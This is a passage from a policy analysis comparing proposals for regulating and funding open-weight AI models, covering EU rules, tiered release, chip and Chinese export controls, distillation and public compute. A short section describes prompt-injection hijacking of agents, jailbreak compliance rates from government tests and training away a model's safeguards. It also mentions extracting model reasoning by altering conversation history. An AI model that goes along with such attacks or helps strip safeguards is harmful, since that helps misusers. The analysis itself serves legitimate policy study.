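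The exemption from documentation ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, run adversarial tests on it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, as the developer of a closed model must. Tse and colleagues add that a company that substantially changes someone else's model can become legally responsible for it as a provider.

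Compute is a rough guide to danger. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 is well above the threshold but Kimi K2.5 is below it, at 5.8 × 10²⁴. The position of K3 depends on how much text Moonshot trained it on. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, and K3 uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. It would cross the threshold at

10²⁵ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

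K3 may not qualify for the exemption anyway, because its licence requires large hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

European law lets developers publish without waiting for permission. It requires them to find and reduce the risks, and regulators can act if they fail. An elected parliament and the member governments passed the law and can amend it.

### Tiered release

A tiered system would leave most models open and restrict the most capable. Three proposals draw the line in different ways.

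Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Government safety institutes would set risk thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry, and developers could publish models that fall below them. If a model above the thresholds had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could apply to download it, much as they apply for medical records from UK Biobank. Others could use it in a sandbox without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues don't give numerical thresholds. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without those models.

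Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, propose three tiers:

- **AI for Learning:** Small models for education, with open weights and no need to identify users.
- **AI for Exploration:** More capable models for research and business. Users register, and the checks tighten as capability rises. Some weights stay open.
- **Frontier AI:** The most capable models, with no public weights. Only vetted organisations get access, and the provider logs what they do.

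A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 for its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure where people use it (*D*), and its purpose and safety record (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S).

For example, a small tutoring model might score 1 on everything and stay open. If someone connected it to the controls of a power station, its score for consequences would rise to 3, and so would its tier. K3 would probably score 3 for capability, in which case Moonshot couldn't publish it, whatever its other scores. Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 for a system that only answers questions to 4 for one that can acquire resources or create other agents. A score of 3 or 4 for autonomy pushes the system towards the top tier.

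This works better for hosted services than for weights. When a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can't know whether someone will use it for homework or in a power station. Capability is the only one of these ratings that depends mostly on the model itself, and even that can rise when someone adds tools or more training. Toh and Jain would use compute as a first indicator and tests of dangerous abilities to set the boundary of the top tier, but they don't specify passing scores.

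Tse and colleagues sort models into zones. Developers can publish a model in the green zone, where even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk. They release a yellow-zone model in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. Tse and colleagues would choose the zone by judgement instead of a formula, considering the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could cope. Z.ai, which helped to write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights after completing its own safety evaluations.

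None of these proposals fully settles whether the threshold for restricting a model's release should move as AI improves. If the top tier covers models "close to the frontier", developers could be allowed to publish a model as capable as K3 once better closed models exist. That would preserve competition, but the model would be no less useful to an attacker. If the threshold stays at a fixed level of dangerous ability, more models will cross it each year, until developers can hardly publish any new ones. A fixed threshold is better at preventing misuse, provided the regulator raises it when defences improve.

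A model can also leak. If 500 researchers are allowed to download it and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Sandboxes are safer because researchers never hold the file. But a developer in a country outside the system can still publish a similar model, as Toh and Jain acknowledge.

Toh and Jain also concede the strongest objection, that restricting frontier models puts their capabilities in fewer hands. Although the best models are already closed, tiers would first restrict the open models just behind the frontier, which do the most to limit what closed developers can charge. Whoever approves users would also gain power, since a government could exclude a hostile newspaper or a foreign university. Toh and Jain reply that a broad middle tier and access for outside researchers would reduce this concentration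 of power. Public criteria and a right of appeal would help keep the choice of users fair.

### Chip controls

Export controls on chips make it harder for rivals to train new models by requiring a licence for the hardware, but they don't restrict anyone's use of a model that is already published. The November 2026 rule also covers rented chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five other countries. Smugglers and front companies can evade such controls, and Amodei describes smuggling as "rampant".

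Zuckerberg supports chip controls too, although he opposes restrictions on foreign open models. The two policies are compatible if America keeps its best models closed, but publishing those models would give away some of the advantage that the controls protect. By Epoch AI's estimates, a Chinese developer that downloaded a model like GPT-5 would have a model trained with about 11 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. The developer would still need chips to run many copies.

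The main objection is that controls make other countries dependent on the US government's permission and encourage them to build their own chips. Supporters reply that building chips takes years, and they want a delay of a few years. The controls do little directly about criminals, who can use models that already exist.

It is hard to say who authorised the November rule. A Commerce Department bureau issued the 132-page document but said the Treasury had written it at the direction of the National Security Council, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*. Christopher Padilla, a former senior trade official, called this unprecedented. The executive can reverse the rule quickly, but other countries could still keep the chip factories they have built in response.

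### Rules against distillation

Companies already act against large-scale distillation without a new law. They can look for and close groups of accounts that ask huge numbers of similar questions. In October, Anthropic stopped users from altering conversation history in ways that helped them extract the model's reasoning, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. The government could add sanctions for the worst offenders. But a determined developer could still spread its questions across thousands of accounts, buy answers from a reseller, or learn from another open model. Rules would slow distillation rather than stop it, and would not affect models people have already downloaded.

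Zuckerberg objects that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, so it is awkward for them to forbid others to learn from those models. The best response is to punish fake accounts and deliberate evasion but allow ordinary learning. This would still help closed developers by slowing their cheapest competitors. A court or regulator should decide what counts as illicit, because companies could use that power against legitimate rivals, as Anthropic's secret weakening of answers suggests.

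### China's own export controls

Beijing might restrict open weights more than Washington has. On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters immediately had to start registering certain transfers, such as foreign licensing deals.

The draft restricts models that have at least two trillion parameters, including K3, or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, also reports a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Shivam says the controls cover models that meet these thresholds and also models trained on important Chinese data. But *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the thresholds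 apply only to models trained on such data, so the controls would cover far fewer models.

The ministries would exempt technology that is already public, and they promise simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences. So the draft would not necessarily stop Moonshot from publishing K3's successor, but it would let officials block the release. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure. That is a reasonable aim, but the licences would also help Beijing decide which countries get the best Chinese models.

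### Early copies for the government

Zuckerberg wants to give the government early copies of new models instead of letting it delay releases. The copies would be checkpoints, which developers save regularly during training, and laboratories would send technical staff with them. He opposes a fixed review period because he thinks the right delay depends on how far ahead American developers are.

An early checkpoint is useful for finding and fixing flaws in important systems but less useful for deciding whether the finished model is safe. Developers often teach a model to reason or use tools late in training, so a test at the halfway point could miss its most dangerous abilities. Officials reportedly asked for the opposite of Zuckerberg's proposal in August, telling companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A government could ask for early copies to help fix important systems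 and a final copy for safety testing.

A laboratory could evade the arrangement by not volunteering or by sending a weak checkpoint. Foreign developers would have no reason to join. Each transfer would also give thieves another chance to steal the weights.

The strongest objection is that the state would have better AI than its citizens. Zuckerberg even suggests that the government should sometimes have a temporary advantage in using advanced systems. An intelligence agency that found a flaw in a popular phone could use it for spying instead of telling the manufacturer, which would leave people in every country exposed.

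Zuckerberg replies that the public would get access soon afterward, so the state's advantage would be brief. A law would make early access safer if it limited the copies to defensive work and required officials to report the flaws they found. The June order is a partial model, since it sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs. But the NSA helps run the clearinghouse, and the agency's spies may want some flaws left open.

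### The proposals compared

The table assumes that officials apply each measure as its supporters describe it. A ban limited to government systems has its own row because its effects differ so much from those of a general ban.

| Proposal | Leading firms | Government over citizens | Other countries | Serious misuse | Who authorises and reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ban on business use of Chinese models | Strengthens American ones | Controls what private firms run | Keep access; China loses customers | Hardly affects attackers; may protect users | President or Congress; easy to lift |
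| Ban in government and critical systems | Small effect | Small effect | Small effect | Protects the most sensitive targets | Government, partly as a customer; easy to lift |
| Mandatory testing | Favours closed developers near the frontier; a capability exemption protects small ones | Regulator can block a release | Needs their cooperation | Could help most with the most capable models | Legislature; can't undo an approved open release |
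| Tiered release | Shields closed developers from their closest open rivals | Officials may choose who gets access | May lose the best open models | Limits easy access, but weights can leak | Regulators or developers; can open a model later |
| Chip export controls | Help American developers; cost Nvidia sales | Small effect at home | Depend on American licences | Indirect effect | Executive; can lift the rule but not undo foreign responses |
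| Action against distillation | Strengthens closed developers | Small, unless users must prove identity | Slows Chinese developers | Indirect effect | Mostly companies now; courts could review it |
| Checkpoint sharing | Little delay; closer ties to officials | Gives the state an early advantage | Gain only if officials share the repairs | Helps defenders if used for repairs | Companies volunteer; can't take back what officials learn |

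## Which proposals would expand open models, and who would gain power?

Companies that give up Chinese models need others to replace them. Cursor, whose Composer 2 model is adapted from Kimi K2.5, told the House committees that it planned to "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint. But the House Homeland Security Committee concluded in the November report that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes that 60% of the token requests Americans sent through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

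Several proposals would create more open models instead of restricting them. The five questions about firms, governments, other countries, misuse and authority apply to these proposals too, because whoever pays for a model or sets the terms of its release gains some power over it.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to support the adoption and use of American open models, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities*.

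*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), from Evans' office, describes two main tasks for the Commerce Department. The department would identify barriers to using American open models and work with developers, including start-ups, to remove them. It would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, such as leaks of personal data, censorship and help with weapons. It would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with "qualified" American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

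A qualified model must come from a US person, a legal term that includes American companies. Models from "covered nations" such as China, or from organisations they control, don't qualify. A model from Mistral presumably wouldn't either, although France is an ally. It is less clear how officials would treat an American company's adaptation of a Chinese model such as Qwen or Kimi. According to the Manhattan Institute, some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are adaptations of this kind.

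The provisions listed by Evans's office include no public computing power or money for training, so the bill would mainly produce information and advice, which could still help a hospital choose a model. In *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of a double standard, because officials would promote American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The Chinese newspaper has a point, since American models can also leak data and write insecure code. The department could answer this criticism by running the same tests on American and foreign models and publishing all the results. The newspaper also praises China's approach as open and inclusive, but six weeks later Chinese ministries proposed export controls on China's largest models.

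A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September. *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026), from House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, lists it on that day's agenda. The full committee would have to vote next. PolicySoup lists the bill as still in committee, but its record omits the September vote, so it is weak evidence of the bill's status in December.

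Congress has little time left to act, because bills that haven't become law lapse when its current term ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so a new version would need their support. Even bipartisan AI bills have moved slowly. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

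### A national initiative

Besides published comparisons, the House committees propose a national initiative that would give qualified American developers public computing power and shared facilities for testing models. Federal agencies would buy the results, so developers could count on some customers. Uren says the committees also suggest a prize contest like those that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has used to speed up work on driverless cars.

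The most contentious part is "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. A start-up might receive a large set of Claude's answers and train its own open model on them. Few closed developers would have reason to help a competitor if they could refuse or set any price. An act of Congress requiring them to provide access would transfer some of their advantage to open developers, and Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against it.

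Federal purchasing would also give officials influence over which developers survive. A president could steer contracts towards a friendly company unless agencies had to publish their criteria and let losing bidders appeal.

Price is a major reason for the initiative. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when customers buy them through a hosted service. The committees didn't calculate the cost of running a Chinese model on private machines, so the saving for a company that does this is uncertain and may be much smaller.

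Members of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, make a cheaper proposal in Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*. They say federal agencies should release the AI tools they build under open licences whenever possible, as they already do with much of their ordinary software. Outsiders could then inspect and reuse tools that taxpayers had paid for, but a tool built for one task, such as sorting benefit claims, could not replace a general-purpose model like Kimi K3.

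They blame America's weak position on policymakers who spent two years treating open AI as a threat. Fear of regulation may have discouraged some developers. But Meta published its Llama models during those years, and no federal law stopped it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

The Manhattan Institute would get closed developers to supply the open models. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on matters such as prices or which customers to serve. Two laboratories that agreed to block the same accounts for suspected distillation might therefore worry about a lawsuit. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for cooperation on security, and the institute wants them to give something in return:

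1. Congress protects laboratories from antitrust liability when they cooperate on safety and against theft and distillation.
2. A laboratory that uses this protection commits to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
3. Independent evaluators assess the risks of each version.
4. If a version passes, the laboratory publishes its weights. Hosts then compete to offer it.

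The schedule matters because American open releases have been voluntary and irregular. A company that spends six months adapting a model wants to know that a successor is coming. The licence matters as well, because a laboratory could keep to the schedule but forbid other companies to host the model, which would leave little competition on price. The institute reports that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

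The trade also needs a rule for models that fail. A laboratory has a reason to submit models it expects to fail if it keeps its legal protection afterward, but it will press the evaluators to pass its models if failure ends that protection. Congress could instead require the laboratory to offer a weaker version within a few months.

Large laboratories would gain room to cooperate, and they might misuse it. If they shared a list of suspected distillers, an honest start-up wrongly placed on it could lose access to every leading model at once. The protection would be safer if it covered only sharing information about specific threats and gave excluded customers a right of appeal. Congress could repeal the protection later, though nobody could withdraw models that had already been published.

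### Can a model be both competitive and safe to publish?

The trade works only if laboratories can publish models that beat the Chinese alternatives, are safe enough to release, and don't give away valuable secrets. The institute argues that such models exist, but only in a "narrow" range.

If capability were a single number, an American release would have to fall between the level of the best Chinese open model (*C*) and the level at which publication becomes too dangerous (*D*). That range exists only while *C* is less than *D*. Chinese developers raise *C* with each new model, while *D* rises only as defences improve.

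Time also limits the range. If the best open models trail closed ones by four months, a six-month-old model published by a laboratory will probably lose to a Chinese open model. To compete, the laboratory would have to publish something close to the model it still charges for. On cyber tasks, the British government's testers put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025, so older models are losing value there too.

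A better reason to think that suitable models exist is that real capabilities can be partly separated from one another. A developer can leave much of the dangerous biology out of the training data and still produce a model that is excellent at programming. Hacking is harder to remove, because a model that can find and fix a security flaw can often exploit it.

The Manhattan Institute cites gpt-oss as evidence that open models needn't be insecure. In tests by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Hijacking means hiding instructions in a web page or document to make an AI agent misbehave. When the centre tried common jailbreaks, or tricks for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison.

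These results matter to a bank that runs an AI agent, because outsiders will try to trick the agent, but they matter much less when an attacker has the weights and can train away the model's resistance to tricks. So gpt-oss shows that an open model can be safer for the organisations that use it, not that a more capable model would be safe to give to criminals.

Chinese developers might also publish a model above *D* first. An American release of similar strength would then add little risk, so evaluators who considered only added risk would approve it. Approving it would keep American models competitive, but the least cautious developer in the world would in effect set everyone's safety standard. Evaluators who applied a fixed limit would refuse the American release and leave the market to the Chinese model.

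### Ten thousand chips for each open laboratory

The ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, calls for several American laboratories to have more than 10,000 leading chips each for building open models. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who doubted that Fable had much influence on K3, started the campaign in 2025. He has worked on open models at AI2, which would be an obvious candidate for funding under this proposal.

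Ten thousand processors running all year provide 87.6 million processor-hours. The rental prices from late 2026 and CoreWeave's two price lists give a rough idea of the rental cost.

| Price used | Per processor-hour | 10,000 processors for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sarı's median for the newest generation | $5.45 | about $480 million |
| CoreWeave's B200, older list | $8.60 | about $750 million |
| CoreWeave's B300, later list | $18.80 | about $1.6 billion |

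A laboratory could probably pay less than CoreWeave's list prices by signing a long contract, or it could buy the hardware. If each processor cost $50,000, including its share of the servers and networking, the cluster would cost $500 million before electricity, buildings and staff. At the two lower rents, three such laboratories would need about $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion a year just to rent chips.

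Suppose each processor in the cluster can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that. The cluster would then perform 8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, it could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in a little over a week and one like GPT-5 in about three months. Failed experiments would add a lot to both times, and the best models would have improved by the time the laboratory finished.

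Funding several laboratories instead of one keeps any single director or official from deciding which American open models exist. It also worsens the unilateralist's curse, the risk that one laboratory's misjudgment is enough to release a harmful model. If each of three laboratories has an independent 5% chance of making that error, the chance of at least one harmful release is about 14%.

Congress has considered dividing public computing power among more users. The CREATE AI Act, one of the bills covered in House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, would make a shared national computing resource for researchers permanent. Many university groups could each use a few processors, which would give them some independence from companies, but no one would get enough compute to build a competitor to K3.

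### A research commons

Konwinski wants public, philanthropic and company money to fund a research commons, where scientists from many institutions could work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. They would share compute, technical staff and access to the best models. He co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for building AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in a large supply of open research.

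Konwinski compares AI with the internet. Telecoms and computing companies could have built closed networks, but researchers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee developed open protocols that anyone could use, and whole industries grew on top of them. He thinks AI is now becoming more closed, because universities that produced many of its basic discoveries can hardly study the systems that resulted.

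He also argues that AI needs outsiders who can find mistakes and challenge assumptions, which is partly how medicine and aviation became safer. A commons would let researchers test training methods from the beginning, which they can't do with a finished set of weights.

The comparison with the internet is weaker on cost. A new computer can use an open protocol almost for free, but Konwinski himself puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Open protocols also didn't stop Google and Amazon, which built on them, from becoming very powerful.

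He concedes that the commons wouldn't match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes scarcity would push researchers towards designs and safety methods that richer laboratories overlook. This is plausible, since Moonshot says it had to concentrate on efficiency for a similar reason. He doesn't say how large the budget should be or who would run the commons. If companies supplied most of the money, they might steer researchers away from work that threatened their products. That would be harder if no funder held a majority on the board and the commons published its rules for allocating compute.

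### Models that several countries build together

OpenEuroLLM is a working example of joint development. Universities, companies and supercomputing centres from several European countries began the project in February 2025 to build open language models for European languages. The European Union provides €20.6 million of the project's three-year budget of €37.4 million, and the researchers also use Europe's public supercomputers.

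Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM's roughly 20 partners, and the European Commission attaches conditions to its grant. The partners decide how to do the work and governments don't vote on each model, so countries share technical work more than political control. One partner, AMD Silo AI, belongs to an American chipmaker. At Sarı's median price, the project's entire budget would cover renting 10,000 of the newest processors for only about a month, so OpenEuroLLM is much better placed to serve neglected languages than to compete with K3.

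A joint project at the scale the ATOM Project wants would need a stronger institution. Some Europeans have called for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states contribute according to national income, but each has one vote in its governing council. Suppose ten countries shared a budget of $1 billion a year, with $750 million for compute and the rest for staff and other expenses. They would pay $100 million each on average. The richest might pay $250 million, but it would still have only one of the ten votes.

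That arrangement protects small countries, but the richest member might prefer to spend its money on its own laboratory. The others could give it more votes in return for its money, but that would make them more like customers. The members would also have to agree on how the model handles disputed history, who may use it for military work, and when to publish the weights. Publication should require a larger majority than most decisions because, unlike a budget, it can't be changed later.

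No single government could easily turn such a project against its own citizens. A country might still lose access if all the computers were in one place and the host government shut them down, so members would need copies of the weights and enough hardware at home to run the model.

### A world standard or a share in the decisions

The American proposals would give other countries more good models to download, but no say in how those models are developed or released. Evans presents his bill as part of a race with "Communist China", and the Manhattan Institute wants American technology to be "the foundation the rest of the world builds on". If the proposals succeed, a ministry in Kenya could keep its copy of an American model, but American developers and officials would still choose the next model's training data, licence and release date.

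A member of a jointly governed project could object to a decision before it was made. Kenya would have this power only if it could join, which would be more affordable if fees depended on national income, as they do at CERN. If Kenya couldn't join, a European project would seem to Kenyans much like an American one, except that several foreign governments would be in charge instead of one.

An American programme could share some decisions without giving up American funding. It might reserve board seats for foreign researchers, let other governments help design the safety tests, or promise to release successor models under the same licence for ten years. These steps would make American models more trustworthy abroad, and perhaps more popular. They would also limit the US government's ability to use the models as leverage, which conflicts with the aims of those who support open release as a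 route to dominance.

### Captured subsidies, weak models and faster attackers

Much of the money for public open models would go to the large cloud companies and Nvidia. Governments can get better value by buying compute jointly, inviting bids from several suppliers and requiring software that runs on more than one kind of chip. They could also require recipients of public money to publish their training code and data, so that they can't keep the most useful knowledge to themselves.

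A public model that is much worse than its competitors would have few users. Uren says the open models American companies publish aren't as good as the Chinese ones. If a public model is a year behind the frontier and a Chinese open model is four months behind, most businesses will choose the Chinese model, and closed developers won't need to lower their prices. The public model might still be worth having for research, rare languages or confidential government work, but it would do little to spread economic power.

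Successful proposals could also help attackers. If, for example, lawful distillation and public compute cut the open-weight lag from four months to two, start-ups and attackers would both get better models sooner. Anyone using the closed model to find and repair flaws would have half as long before a comparable open model came out.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because China already produces most of the capable ones. These models would help organisations that want to use AI responsibly, but they wouldn't replace the more dangerous models already in circulation, because attackers can keep using whichever model is most useful to them. Public funding would do most for safety if it supported research on tamper-resistant safeguards and if funders accepted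 that some of the models they fund should stay unpublished.

### The proposals compared

The table assumes that each programme receives enough money to do what its supporters intend.

| Proposal | Leading firms | Government over citizens | Other countries | Serious misuse | Who authorises and reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Helps American open developers a little | Small effect; official warnings may steer buyers | Get comparisons but no say | Little direct effect | Congress; can repeal it |
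| National open-weight initiative | Helps open developers catch closed ones | Officials choose whom to fund and buy from | Get more models but no say | Could give attackers better models sooner | Congress and agencies; can stop funding |
| Safe harbour for scheduled releases | Gives closed developers legal protection but weakens their exclusivity | Small effect if evaluators are independent | Get regular releases but no say | Depends on the evaluations | Congress; can't recall releases |
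| Several laboratories with 10,000 chips each | Creates competitors; pays chip and cloud companies | Funders gain influence, spread over several laboratories | Get more models but no say | More developers could make a mistaken release | Funders; can stop later models |
| Research commons | Gives researchers an alternative to private laboratories | Small if no funder controls the board | Gain a say only if it admits them | More safety research, but also wider knowledge | Its members and funders |
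| Jointly built public model | Adds a competitor if it is good enough | Harder for one government to abuse | Members share decisions; others can only download | A joint vote can prevent one member's mistake | Member governments; can't recall releases |
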